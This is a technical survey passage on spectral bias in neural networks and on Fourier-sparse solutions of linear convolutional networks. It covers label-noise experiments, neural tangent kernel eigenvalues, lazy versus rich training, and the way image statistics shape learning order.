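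Computing the full Fourier transform is infeasible for images, so Rahaman et al. tracked the order in which the network learned frequencies indirectly, using label noise. They added the noise $\sin(k\lVert x\rVert)$, scaled by an amplitude, to the training labels (0 and 1) of two classes of MNIST digits, trained the same network with squared loss, and measured its validation loss against the clean labels. Low-frequency noise raised the best validation loss, especially at larger amplitudes, while high-frequency noise hardly affected it. With high-frequency noise, the validation loss dipped early in training, when the network had learned the digits but not yet the noise, and then rose again. The dip became more pronounced as the noise frequency increased.

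"High" is a relative term in this experiment. At $k=0.5$, one of the higher settings, one cycle of the noise spans $2\pi/0.5\approx12.6$ units of $\lVert x\rVert$. The norm of an MNIST image cannot exceed $\sqrt{784}=28$, so the noise completes little more than two cycles between a blank image and an all-white one.

In a follow-up experiment with a finer frequency scale, Rahaman et al. replaced waves with the eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel on the MNIST images. These eigenfunctions look like sinusoids and can be ranked from smooth to rapidly oscillating. The researchers added noise to the labels, making it stronger for the more rapidly oscillating eigenfunctions. The network matched the clean labels at around the 200th step, when the validation loss dipped, and fitted the noise afterwards.

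Xu et al. trained classifiers on unaltered labels and measured the training in two ways. In the first, they took the Fourier transform of the labels and of the network's outputs along the first principal component, the direction in which the images vary most, and tracked the relative error at selected frequencies. The error shrank first at low frequencies, both for a fully connected tanh network on MNIST and for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Other directions gave similar results.

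The second method covers all directions at once. They replaced the label of each image $x_i$ with a weighted average of all the labels,

$$y_i^{\text{low}}=\frac{\sum_j y_j\,e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\delta}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\delta}},$$

and treated this average as the low-frequency part of the labelling and the remainder $y_i-y_i^{\text{low}}$ as the high-frequency part. They split the network's outputs in the same way and compared the relative errors of the two parts. The low part converged much faster over a large range of $\delta$, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, with squared loss and with cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers), and in networks up to the size of VGG16, a well-known 16-layer convolutional network.

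The networks therefore first learn the part of the labelling that nearby images share. Xu et al. also found that low frequencies dominate the labels of both datasets, so their experiments alone can't rule out that the networks learned low frequencies first because they made up more of the labels. The runs with rising amplitudes rule this out, but only for a function of one variable.

### How a kernel sets the speed at each frequency

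For very wide networks we can calculate the order. Xu, Zhang and Cai (2025), in *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*, give the derivation for squared loss. Gradient descent with a small learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights $\theta$ according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\eta\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\nabla_\theta f(x_i).$$

As the weights move, the output at any input $x$ changes at the rate

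$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\eta\sum_iK(x,x_i)\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a training step that corrects the output at $x'$ also changes the output at $x$.

$K$ normally changes as the weights change. In a very wide network with suitably scaled random starting weights, however, each weight barely moves during training, a situation known as the lazy regime, and $K$ stays close to its initial value. The errors on the training points, collected in a vector $r$, then obey $dr/dt=-\eta Kr$ with a fixed matrix $K$. If $e_j$ is an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$, the corresponding component of the error is

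$$e_j\cdot r(t)=e^{-\eta\lambda_jt}\;e_j\cdot r(0).$$

Each component of the error shrinks at its own rate, independently of the others. Starting larger does not make a component shrink faster in relative terms, which agrees with the runs in which the high-frequency components were the larger ones.

What remains is to show that slow waves have large eigenvalues. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, did this for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and training points spread evenly around a circle. The kernel then depends only on the angle $\theta$ between two points:

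$$K(\theta)=\frac{(1+\cos\theta)(\pi-|\theta|)}{4\pi}.$$

Applying it to the errors is a circular convolution, so its eigenvectors are sines and cosines, for the same reason that the convolutional layers of the previous section never mix frequencies. The kernel is largest at $\theta=0$ and falls off on both sides, so a correction at one point also moves its neighbours in the same direction. If the errors form a slow wave, neighbouring errors have the same sign and the corrections reinforce one another. If they form a fast wave, the corrections mostly cancel. For a wave with $k$ cycles around the circle, the eigenvalue is proportional to

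$$\frac{1}{\pi^2k^2}\ \ (k\ge3\text{ odd}),\qquad \frac{k^2+1}{\pi^2(k^2-1)^2}\ \ (k\ge2\text{ even}),$$

and both expressions approach $1/(\pi^2k^2)$ as $k$ grows. The time needed to reduce an error to a given fraction of its initial size is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue, so it grows as $k^2$.

The eigenvalue for a wave with 5 cycles is $45^2/5^2=81$ times the eigenvalue for one with 45 cycles, so the 45-cycle wave takes 81 times as long to learn. By the time the error at 5 cycles has fallen to 5% of its initial value, the error at 45 cycles has fallen only to $0.05^{1/81}$, or about 96%.

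Basri et al. checked the law by training networks on one pure wave at a time and counting the epochs (passes through the data) until the error fell to 5%. A network with one hidden layer of 4,000 units needed a number of epochs proportional to $k^{1.94}$ to learn a wave of frequency $k$. A network with five hidden layers gave the same exponent, and a ten-layer residual network (one with connections that skip layers) gave 2.11. For points on an ordinary sphere, the theory predicts roughly $k^3$, and the measured exponents were between 2.7 and 3.1. Their numerical estimates suggest that the exponent keeps growing with the dimension of the data. With an exponent of 10, doubling the frequency would multiply the learning time by about 1,000.

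The proof assumes that the inputs have unit length and are spread uniformly over the circle or sphere, that the loss is squared error, and that only the first layer's weights are trained. The theorem that Basri et al. build on also requires the number of hidden units to grow with the seventh power of the number of training points. For the 1,001 points in their circle experiments, that factor alone is about $10^{21}$. The law evidently holds well outside these conditions, since it described networks with a few hundred or a few thousand units per layer and, in one test, training with cross-entropy loss (with an exponent of 2.34). But all of these tests used simple waves on evenly spread data. For photographs, the eigenvectors of $K$ need not be waves, and Basri et al. leave open how far results from the lazy regime apply to large practical systems.

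### Fast waves need large weights

Rahaman et al. gave an earlier explanation that does not require wide networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear: it divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. In one dimension its graph is a chain of straight segments, and each corner contributes to the Fourier transform at frequency $k$ an amount equal to the change of slope divided by $k^2$. With $D$ inputs, Rahaman et al. show that the transform falls off as $|k|^{-(D+1)}$ in almost every direction, and as slowly as $|k|^{-2}$ in the directions perpendicular to a boundary between two regions. The numerator is at most the number of regions times the steepest slope of the network, and that slope is at most

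$$\lVert W_1\rVert\,\lVert W_2\rVert\cdots\lVert W_{L+1}\rVert,$$

where $\lVert W_l\rVert$ is the spectral norm of layer $l$, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input.

A network with small weights therefore can't produce fast waves with large amplitudes. A sine of amplitude 1 with 50 cycles on the unit interval has a maximum slope of $2\pi\cdot50\approx314$, compared with about 31 for a sine with 5 cycles. Training increases the weights gradually, so the network becomes steep enough for the slow wave first. Rahaman et al. tracked the spectral norm of every layer and found that it increased as the network fitted higher frequencies, both when the target's frequency components had equal amplitudes and when the amplitudes rose with frequency.

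This bound limits what the network can represent at a given stage of training, but it doesn't determine how quickly the network fits the frequencies it can represent. The account also assumes that the target is steeper than the initial network. Rahaman et al. also argue that the gradient of the network's Fourier transform falls off with frequency, at most one power of $k$ more slowly than the transform itself, so a training step changes the error less at high frequencies. Basri et al. object that this analysis requires the network to output zero outside a bounded region and doesn't explicitly predict how long learning takes.

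### Function frequency in modern image classifiers

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues extended the label-noise test to CIFAR-10 classifiers with ten outputs. The usual training label $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They replaced it with

$$\bar y=(1-S(x))\,y+\tfrac{1}{10}S(x),$$

so that a fraction $S(x)$ of the label is spread evenly over all ten classes, and this fraction varies as a wave in $\lVert x\rVert$. They then subtracted the validation loss on the altered labels from the loss on the clean ones. The difference increases as the network starts to follow the wave. Networks learned the slowest waves almost immediately and never learned the fastest in 250 epochs. Wider networks learned a given frequency more readily.

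This method changes the training data and requires a new network for every frequency. The second method works on any trained network. It moves in a straight line from one validation image to another in 50 to 100 equal steps, records the class probabilities at each step, and computes how much of their Fourier transform lies above a fixed frequency. To check the measure, Fridovich-Keil et al. applied it to the wavy labels of the first method, whose frequency they knew, and confirmed that it increased with that frequency. For CIFAR-10, they averaged over 2,000 paths between images of the same class and 9,000 between images of different classes.

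During training, the function frequency rose on paths between classes and fell on paths within a class. Across six architectures, the more accurate models had higher frequencies between classes and lower frequencies within them. The gap between the two frequencies also widened with more training data, better data augmentation, and self-distillation (training a second copy of a network on the outputs of the first). Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, widened the gap at low strength, but strong Mixup reduced both the gap and the accuracy.

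On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the frequency between classes again rose during training. The frequency within classes fell for some architectures, such as ResNets. It rose for others, such as CoAtNets, but more slowly than between classes. The classes with the highest within-class frequency in a ResNet tended to have the most varied images.

So a network's function frequency rises between classes during training, but on CIFAR-10 it fell within them. Part of this difference may arise because frequency was measured on probabilities. If a linear classifier's score rises steadily from one class to the other, increasing its weights changes the probability from a gentle slope to a sharp step at the boundary, with flat stretches on either side. The measured frequency would then rise between classes and fall within them, even though the direction of $\beta$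 had not changed. Measurements on probabilities can't distinguish this sharpening from a change in the shape of the scores.

### Where the bias weakens or disappears

*Spectral methods* (2026) still refers to low-to-high learning as a hypothesis, and there are known exceptions. The simplest concerns the constant term that most networks add to the input of each neuron. Basri et al. proved that without it, a ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot represent waves with 3, 5, 7 or any higher odd number of cycles around the circle. To see why, write a neuron without a constant as

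$$\max(0,w\cdot x)=\tfrac12\,w\cdot x+\tfrac12\,|w\cdot x|.$$

The first term is a wave with one cycle. The second is unchanged when $x$ becomes $-x$, so it contains only even frequencies. Such a network can therefore learn a wave with 4 cycles but not one with 3.

How strongly a network favours low frequencies depends partly on its activation function. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Hong, Siegel and colleagues, 2022) replaces the ReLU with a "Hat", which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0, and is zero everywhere else. The paper analyses a network of $n$ evenly spaced neurons in which only the output weights are trained. With ReLUs, the high-frequency components are learned slowest, and the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning speeds grows as $n^4$, or on the order of $10^8$ for 100 neurons. With Hats whose width matches the spacing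 of the neurons, the ratio stays bounded as $n$ grows. ReLU neurons overlap heavily because each is non-zero everywhere on one side of its corner, while a narrow Hat affects only its own neighbourhood.

They then trained networks with 8,000 hidden units on $\sin x+\sin3x+\sin5x$. The ReLU and tanh networks learned the three waves from lowest to highest frequency, and the Hat network did not. But the Hat network's starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.8, against 0.1 for the other two. A second experiment used $\text{Hat}(100p)$, which amounts to multiplying the first layer's weights by 100. The experiments therefore changed the activation function and the scale of the weights together.

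**Initialisation.** The scale of the weights matters by itself, as a formula in the 2025 review by Xu and colleagues shows for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. A neuron $a\tanh(wx+b)$ contains the frequency $k$ with a strength proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sinh\!\big(\pi |k|/2|w|\big)},$$

and the gradient for its output weight $a$ contains the same factor. With $|w|=1$, the factor is about 560 times larger at $k=1$ than at $k=5$. With $|w|=10$ it is only 5.5 times larger. Small starting weights thus produce a strong preference for low frequencies and large ones a weak preference. Hong et al. also cite an analysis in which a network with sigmoid units (similar in shape to tanh) has no spectral bias at all when suitably initialised.

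Spectral bias is a problem for researchers who solve differential equations with neural networks, and the 2025 review collects their remedies. One remedy is to multiply the input by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, and feed each scaled copy to its own small network. A function that oscillates quickly in $x$ oscillates 128 times more slowly in $128x$, so the network that receives $128x$ has a slowly varying function to fit. On a rapidly varying solution of a Poisson equation, eight such networks with 400 units per layer in each succeeded where one ordinary network with 3,200 units per layer failed.

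Another remedy is to include derivatives of the output in the loss, which gives the error at frequency $k$ a weight that grows with $k$. In the kernel calculation on the circle, a squared loss on first derivatives would multiply the learning speed at frequency $k$ by $k^2$, cancelling the $1/k^2$ decay of the eigenvalues. The review reports that such losses speed up the learning of high frequencies in practice, but that networks trained with them generally still learn low frequencies first, and that high-order derivatives can make training unstable.

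Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, used spectral bias to find correlation functions, which describe how quantities at different points of a physical system vary together. They trained small networks to satisfy a symmetry equation, gave them the behaviour at one end of the interval, and fixed the value at a single point. Infinitely many functions meet these conditions, but the networks came within a few percent of the known answers. Ghosh et al. attribute this to spectral bias and to the unusual smoothness of the physical solutions. Smooth activation functions worked better than ReLUs.

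**Curved data.** Rahaman et al. placed one-dimensional data on flower-shaped curves in the plane and asked the network to fit waves of 20 to 200 cycles along the curve. The more petals the curve had, the weaker the spectral bias and the easier the task. The horizontal coordinate of a flower with 20 petals shows why. At position $z$ along the curve it is

$$\big(1+\tfrac12\sin(2\pi\cdot20z)\big)\cos(2\pi z)=\cos(2\pi z)+\tfrac14\sin(2\pi\cdot19z)+\tfrac14\sin(2\pi\cdot21z).$$

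The horizontal coordinate is a linear function on the plane, so its frequency there is zero, but along the curve it contains waves of 19 and 21 cycles. Spectral bias applies to frequency in the input space. When the data lie on a sufficiently curved surface, a network can therefore fit labels that alternate quickly along the data with a function that varies slowly in the space around them.

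## Does either result imply the other?

Neither result implies the other. A linear convolutional network can learn Fourier-sparse weights without any spectral bias, and a fully connected ReLU network can have spectral bias without preferring any image frequency.

### Fourier sparsity without spectral bias

The linear convolutional networks of Gunasekar and colleagues end training with a $\beta$ that uses few image frequencies. But such a network computes $\beta\cdot x$ throughout training, and this function has function frequency zero whatever the value of $\beta$, so training can't progress from low function frequencies to high ones. The class label contains high function frequencies from the first step, and the class probability sharpens as $\beta$ grows, whether $\beta$ is sparse or dense.

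A linear network fits the slow part of a target and never fits the rest. This limit comes from what linear networks can represent, although it could be seen as the strongest possible low-frequency bias. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and the target is $\sin(s\,v\cdot x)$ for a pattern $v$ of length 1. The best linear fit explains 85% of the target's variance when $s=1$ and 0.2% when $s=3$, and further training cannot improve on this. A fully connected linear network has the same limit, even though its $\beta$ is generally not Fourier-sparse.

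In a nonlinear network, using few image frequencies doesn't keep the function frequency low either. The function $\sin(50\,u\cdot x)$ from the first section depends on a single low-frequency image pattern but has a function frequency of 50.

### Spectral bias without a preferred image frequency

For the other direction, take a fully connected ReLU network whose first-layer weights start as independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance. Let $R$ be any rotation or reflection of the input space, and compare two training runs. The first uses images $x_i$ and starts with a weight vector $w$ for each first-layer neuron. The second uses images $Rx_i$ and starts with $Rw$, with all later layers the same as in the first run. Since

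$$(Rw)\cdot(Rx_i)=w\cdot x_i,$$

every neuron has the same output in both runs, and so the errors are the same too. The gradient for $w$ is a weighted sum of the training images, $\sum_i c_ix_i$. In the second run it is $R\sum_i c_ix_i$, so after one step the first-layer weights of the second network are still $R$ times those of the first. The same holds after every later step, and the second network's output on $Rx$ always equals the first network's output on $x$.

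Gaussian weights of equal variance are as likely to start at the rotated weights $Rw$ as at $w$, so the network learns equally fast, averaged over random starts, from the original and the rotated images. This holds for any width, depth, loss and step size, provided the updates are proportional to the gradient. Adam rescales each weight separately, which breaks the symmetry for general rotations but keeps it for rearrangements of the pixels.

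We can now choose the reflection that exchanges $u$, the pattern with one cycle per width, and $v$, the pattern with 15 cycles, and leaves every pattern perpendicular to both unchanged. Suppose the training images come from a distribution that is the same in every direction. The reflection turns the task of learning $\sin(s\,u\cdot x)$ into the task of learning $\sin(s\,v\cdot x)$, so on average the two take equally long, whatever the value of $s$. Raising $s$ slows down both, by spectral bias. (Photographs do not vary equally in every direction, so a fully connected network trained on them can acquire a preference from the data.)

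The kernel that Basri and colleagues derived for wide networks has the same symmetry because it depends only on the angle between two inputs. In one experiment, they placed their circle of data at a random rotation in 30-dimensional space and trained a ten-layer residual network on it. Learning time still grew roughly as the square of the function frequency, although the 30 coordinates had no spatial order and therefore no meaningful image frequency.

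### Shuffling the pixels

Rearranging the pixels is one of these rotations and reflections. It scrambles image frequencies but not function frequencies, as the first section explained, so it gives a simple test of which kind of frequency a result concerns.

Swapping the second and third pixels of the four-pixel image $x=(2.5,\,-0.5,\,0.5,\,-0.5)$, which has label $+1$, gives $x'=(2.5,\,0.5,\,-0.5,\,-0.5)$. The largest Fourier coefficient of $x$ is at frequency 2, while the largest coefficients of $x'$ are at the mirrored pair of frequencies 1 and 3. The magnitudes for $x'$ at frequencies 0 to 3 are $(1,\,1.58,\,1,\,1.58)$.

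The fully connected linear network learns $x/7$ before the swap and $x'/7$ after it, so its solution undergoes the same swap as the image. The two-layer convolutional network learns

$$\beta=\tfrac14(1,-1,1,-1)\quad\text{before, and}\quad \beta'=\tfrac1{10}(3,\,1,\,-3,\,-1)\quad\text{after.}$$

The first is the highest-frequency wave possible, and the second has one cycle per row. Swapping the pixels of $\beta$ would give $\tfrac14(1,1,-1,-1)$, which also scores 1 on $x'$, but this vector's $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_1$ is 0.71, compared with 0.63 for $\beta'$.

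The two convolutional solutions can also classify new images differently. The swap leaves the image $(1,0,0,2)$ unchanged because its second and third pixels are equal. The convolutional network trained on $x$ gives this image a score of $-0.25$, and the one trained on $x'$ gives it $+0.1$, so the predicted class changes. The fully connected network gives it 0.21 whether it is trained on $x$ or $x'$.

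For one image and two layers, Yun and colleagues prove convergence to the $\ell_1$ solution without assuming that anything converges. They only require the first layer to start with larger weights than the second at every frequency.

### The two results side by side

| | Fourier sparsity | Spectral bias |
|---|---|---|
| **What we transform** | The predictor $\beta$, over pixel positions | The function $f$, over all possible inputs |
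| **End of training or order** | The direction of $\beta$ at the end | The order in which the network fits parts of the target |
| **Architecture** | Linear networks with full-width convolutions | Nonlinear networks; proofs mostly for wide, fully connected ones |
| **Loss** | Exponential; squared loss only with small starting weights | Squared in the proofs; also seen with cross-entropy |
| **Role of the data** | Determines which image frequencies remain | Supplies the target; the proof assumes evenly spread inputs |
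| **What "low" would mean** | $\beta$ varies slowly from pixel to pixel; the result doesn't favour this | The output varies slowly as the image changes; the result favours this |
| **Effect of a fixed pixel shuffle** | Can change the solution by more than a shuffle | None, for a fully connected network |

The data can affect spectral bias more than the table suggests. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues describe follow-up work by Basri et al. in which networks trained on unevenly spaced inputs learned faster where the samples were denser. The learned function therefore had higher frequencies in those regions at a given point in training.

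### Lazy and rich training

The proofs of the two results also mostly concern different training regimes. Most proofs of spectral bias assume the lazy regime described in the previous section. Fourier sparsity requires the rich regime, in which the weights move far from their starting values and the neural tangent kernel changes with them.

Large starting weights lead to lazy training. Multiplying all the starting weights of an $L$-layer linear network by $\alpha$ multiplies the gradient of its output by $\alpha^{L-1}$. The weights then need to move only about $1/\alpha^{L-1}$ as far to change the output by a fixed amount. Since they are also $\alpha$ times larger, their relative change is about $1/\alpha^{L}$ of what it was. With two layers and $\alpha=10$, the relative change is about 100 times smaller.

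Lazy training with squared loss picks the solution closest to the starting function in a norm determined by the kernel. As Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, no kernel can produce the frequency-domain penalty of linear convolutional networks. A norm that comes from a kernel must satisfy

$$\lVert a+b\rVert^2+\lVert a-b\rVert^2=2\lVert a\rVert^2+2\lVert b\rVert^2.$$

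In the lazy regime, training a linear convolutional network favors solutions with a small kernel (RKHS) norm, and every such norm satisfies the parallelogram law, $\|a+b\|^2+\|a-b\|^2=2\|a\|^2+2\|b\|^2$. The $\ell_1$ norm violates this law. With $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,1)$, the left side is 8 and the right side is 4. A linear convolutional network in the lazy regime therefore can't have the $\ell_1$ bias that produces Fourier sparsity.

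Woodworth and colleagues worked out what happens between the two regimes for a two-layer diagonal network, the form a full-width convolutional network takes in Fourier coordinates. They used squared loss, infinitely small steps and starting weights all equal to $\alpha$, arranged so that the network's output starts at zero. Of all the predictors that fit the data, training finds the one that minimises

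$$Q_\alpha(\beta)=\alpha^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right),\qquad q(z)=2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac z2 .$$

When $\alpha$ is large, $z$ is small and $q(z)\approx z^2/4$, so $Q_\alpha$ behaves like the squared $\ell_2$ norm. When $\alpha$ is small, $q$ grows like $|z|\log|z|$, and $Q_\alpha$ slowly approaches a multiple of the $\ell_1$ norm as $\alpha$ shrinks. For example, the sparse predictor $(1,0,0,0)$ and the dense predictor $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ have the same $\ell_2$ norm, but the sparse one has half the $\ell_1$ norm. The ratio of the sparse predictor's $Q_\alpha$ to the dense one's is 0.99 at $\alpha=1$, 0.61 at $\alpha=0.1$, 0.55 at $\alpha=0.01$ and 0.53 at $\alpha=0.001$.

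Closely approximating the $\ell_1$ solution can require an exponentially small $\alpha$, whereas a polynomially large $\alpha$ is enough for the $\ell_2$ solution. With three or more layers, a polynomially small $\alpha$ is also enough for the $\ell_1$ solution. In this regression setting, the small-$\alpha$ limit minimizes the $\ell_1$ norm at every depth $L$, whereas in classification the penalty is $\ell_{2/L}$.

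The regime also affects how much data a network needs. In a regression problem with $d$ inputs, of which only $r$ matter, the $\ell_1$ solution predicts well with on the order of $r\log d$ samples, while the $\ell_2$ solution needs on the order of $d$. A linear convolutional network can therefore learn a target that uses few image frequencies from fewer samples in the rich regime than in the lazy one.

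### Linear convolutional networks with large starting weights

Yun et al. extend this analysis to full-width convolutional networks of any depth, for images that are symmetric about their first pixel. All the filters start as the same symmetric filter, multiplied by $\alpha$, and the output layer starts at zero. When $\alpha$ is large, the network minimises

$$\sum_d\frac{\hat\beta[d]^2}{\hat w[d]^{2L-2}},$$

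where $\hat w$ is the Fourier transform of the unscaled starting filter. This penalty makes a frequency cheap if it is strong in the starting filter.

The image $x=(2.5,-0.5,0.5,-0.5)$ satisfies the symmetry condition. Suppose a two-layer network is trained to output 1 on it, and its starting filter has Fourier coefficients proportional to $(2,1,1,1)$. With a large $\alpha$, the solution is $\hat\beta=(4,1,2,1)/10$. It uses every frequency and gives the most weight to frequency 0, although frequency 2 is the strongest in the image. With a very small $\alpha$, the same network learns a predictor with almost all its weight on frequency 2. If the starting filter has equal coefficients at all frequencies, the large-$\alpha$ solution is $x/7$, the same as for a fully connected network.

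According to the theorems for classification, the starting weights of two-layer networks stop mattering as the loss goes to zero, but in practice training ends earlier. Yun et al. trained two-layer linear networks on two examples with two pixels each, using starting scales of 0.01, 0.5 and 1. After two million steps the loss was about $10^{-5}$ or lower, but the direction of $\beta$ still depended noticeably on the starting weights.

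In the classification problem with the single image $x$, suppose both layers of the convolutional network start with the same filter, whose Fourier coefficients all equal $a$, and the steps are very small. By the growth formula in the section on Fourier sparsity, $\hat\beta$ is then proportional to $(1,1,y,1)$, where $y$ starts at 1 and increases during training. The score is $a^2(2y^2+3y)$. To reach a loss of $10^{-5}$, the score must be about 11.5, which gives $y\approx239$ for $a=0.01$ but only $y\approx1.8$ for $a=1$. The network with $a=1$ is not Fourier-sparse in any useful sense. To make it as sparse as the network with $a=0.01$, we would have to train it until the loss was about $e^{-115{,}000}$.

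The balance between layers in the starting weights also helps determine whether training is rich or lazy. In a diagonal network where each input passes through two weights $u$ and $v$, *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that the transition depends on the starting value of $2(u^2+v^2)$, with small values giving rich training. Starting at $u=v=0.1$ gives 0.04. Starting at $u=10$ and $v=0.001$ gives the same product $uv$ but a value of 200, which pushes the network towards the lazy regime.

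The other property is width. Woodworth et al. analysed a network in which each input has $k$ hidden units of its own and all weights start as random numbers of size $\alpha$. The initial predictor has size about $\alpha^2\sqrt k$, but whether training is lazy depends on $\alpha^2k$. With a million units and $\alpha=0.01$, these quantities are 0.1 and 100, so training can be lazy even though the initial outputs are small. This matters for convolutional networks with many parallel filters. Jagadeesan et al. found that extra filters leave the penalty unchanged for greyscale images, but their result concerns the smallest weights that can produce a given $\beta$, and lazy training need not find those weights.

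In experiments with deep ReLU networks, Woodworth et al. found that standard initialisations lie right at the edge of the lazy regime. Ordinary networks may therefore not closely fit the assumptions of either set of proofs, although the experiments in the previous section also showed spectral bias outside the lazy limit.

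## Why are low image frequencies often learned first as well?

Networks trained on photographs usually respond to broad patterns of light and dark before fine detail because photographs vary much more at low image frequencies than at high ones. Linear regression shows the same order, and spectral bias can't be the cause there because a linear model stays at function frequency zero throughout training.

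### Photographs and linear regression

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, citing a 1992 study by Tolhurst, Tadmor and Chao, note that the amplitudes of a natural image's Fourier coefficients are roughly proportional to one over the image frequency. Power is the square of amplitude. If we write $q$ for a pair $(a,b)$ and $|q|=\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ for its size, the average power is

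$$S_q=\mathbb E\,|\hat x[q]|^2\;\propto\;\frac1{|q|^2}.$$

Now fit $\beta\cdot x$ to labels $y$ with a squared loss, after subtracting the averages from both. With small steps and learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent moves the weights according to

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}=-\eta\,\mathbb E\big[(\beta\cdot x-y)\,x\big].$$

The Fourier transform of the right-hand side contains averages of products $\hat x[q]\,\hat x[r]^*$. To simplify these we have to assume that the images are stationary: the covariance between two pixels depends only on the displacement between them, not on where in the picture they lie. Shifting every image by a pixel then leaves all the averages unchanged. But the shift also multiplies $\hat x[q]\,\hat x[r]^*$ by a phase that depends on $q-r$, so its average must be zero unless $q=r$. The equation therefore separates by frequency:

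$$\frac{d\hat\beta[q]}{dt}=-\eta S_q\big(\hat\beta[q]-\hat\beta^*[q]\big),\qquad \hat\beta[q](t)=\big(1-e^{-\eta S_qt}\big)\,\hat\beta^*[q],$$

where $\beta^*$ is the least-squares solution and training starts from zero. Each weight approaches its final value at a rate proportional to the power of the images at that frequency. Frequency 8 has $1/64$ of the power of frequency 1, so it takes 64 times as long. When the weight at frequency 1 has reached 95% of its final value, the weight at frequency 8 has reached 4.6%.

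The gap is even larger for the patterns $u$ (1 cycle per width) and $v$ (15 cycles) from the first section. The functions $u\cdot x$ and $v\cdot x$ have the same function frequency, but linear regression takes 225 times as long to learn $v\cdot x$.

These ratios describe progress relative to the final weight. In absolute terms, the weight at frequency $q$ initially grows at the rate $\eta S_q\hat\beta^*[q]$. If the best predictor has a weight 64 times larger at frequency 8 than at frequency 1, the two weights initially grow at the same rate.

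Stationarity is a reasonable approximation for a large, varied set of photographs but a poor one for MNIST, where every digit sits in the middle of the frame. Even photographs aren't exactly stationary, since they tend to have sky at the top and their left and right edges don't join up as the discrete Fourier transform assumes. Without stationarity, the equation separates along the principal components of the images instead of along waves, and the components with the most variance are learned first. Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023), in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, credit Hacohen and Weinshall with the name "principal component bias" for this kind of ordering.

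The calculation is a special case of the kernel argument for spectral bias. The neural tangent kernel of a linear model is $K(x,x')=x\cdot x'$, and its eigenvalues on the training images are proportional to the powers $S_q$. In the circle experiments of Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, the data were spread evenly and the ReLU kernel determined the order in which frequencies were learned. The linear kernel weights all image frequencies equally, so here the order comes entirely from the data.

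### What a second layer changes

Linear regression eventually learns the weight for every image frequency, but a linear convolutional network with small starting weights may never learn the weights for weak frequencies.

Pinson and colleagues studied a network with one full-width filter followed by a fully connected layer, trained with squared loss. They represented the dataset as a matrix whose rows are the average image of each class, and split this matrix into modes with a singular value decomposition. Each mode has an image-shaped pattern $\phi$ that separates some classes from others, and a singular value $s$ that measures its strength. The network learns the modes one after another in sudden transitions, strongest first, each in a time proportional to $1/s$.

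Within a mode, the frequencies of the filter $w$ compete. While the network has learned little of the mode, the analysis gives approximately

$$|\hat w[q]|^2\;\propto\;e^{\,2n\eta\,s\,|\hat\phi[q]|\,t},$$

where $n$ is the width of the image in pixels. Suppose $\hat\phi$ is eight times larger at frequency 1 than at frequency 8. By the time the squared coefficient at frequency 1 has grown 10,000-fold, the one at frequency 8 has grown by a factor of $10{,}000^{1/8}\approx3.2$. If the network now predicts this mode correctly, the error that drives both coefficients is gone, and the one at frequency 8 stops growing close to its starting value. This is the exponential growth that produced Fourier sparsity in the two-layer example earlier, and it happens here with squared loss because the starting weights are small.

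The competition favours strong frequencies, whether they are low or high. In one experiment, Pinson et al. gave each class a single wave as its image. The first class was a uniform image, and the others had randomly chosen frequencies and decreasing amplitudes. This removed the link between low frequency and high power found in photographs. The network still learned the classes in order of amplitude, as the theory predicted.

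Pinson et al. also trained on the first four classes of CIFAR-10. The filter ended up as a sparse mixture of the dominant frequencies of the modes. Frequencies that had grown during an early mode had a head start in later ones. A fully connected linear network learned all the modes after about 18,000 samples and then began to overfit. The convolutional network needed many more samples but didn't overfit, which they tentatively attribute to its use of few frequencies.

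Deeper networks with 8 × 8 filters, with and without ReLUs, also learned the modes of CIFAR-10 in stages. For these networks, Pinson et al. tracked the modes but not the filters' frequencies, so the experiment supports staged learning but doesn't test the competition.

Their result doesn't conflict with spectral bias, since it is about the image frequencies of a linear network's filter. They call it "seemingly at odds" with spectral bias because the bias they find is towards dominant frequencies rather than low ones, and they leave the relationship to future work. They also observe that broad differences in shape correspond to low image frequencies, and that the network learns these differences first. On photographs, a bias towards dominant frequencies will therefore usually look like a bias towards low ones.

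### Where the training data are dense

Uneven data affect spectral bias too, and in the kernel theory we can say by how much. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, returned to the ReLU network on the circle but let the density of training points, $p(x)$, vary from one region to another. They assumed that it is constant within each region. The eigenfunctions of the kernel then satisfy

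$$f''(x)=-\frac{p(x)}{\pi\lambda}\,f(x),$$

where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. In a region of constant density the solution is a wave of some frequency $\kappa$ with $\kappa^2=p/(\pi\lambda)$, so

$$\lambda=\frac{p}{\pi\kappa^2}.$$

Learning time is therefore proportional to $\kappa^2/p$, where $\kappa$ is the function frequency and $p$ is the data density. It also grows with $\kappa^2$ when the data are evenly spread. A single eigenfunction oscillates faster where the data are denser, with a local frequency proportional to $\sqrt p$.

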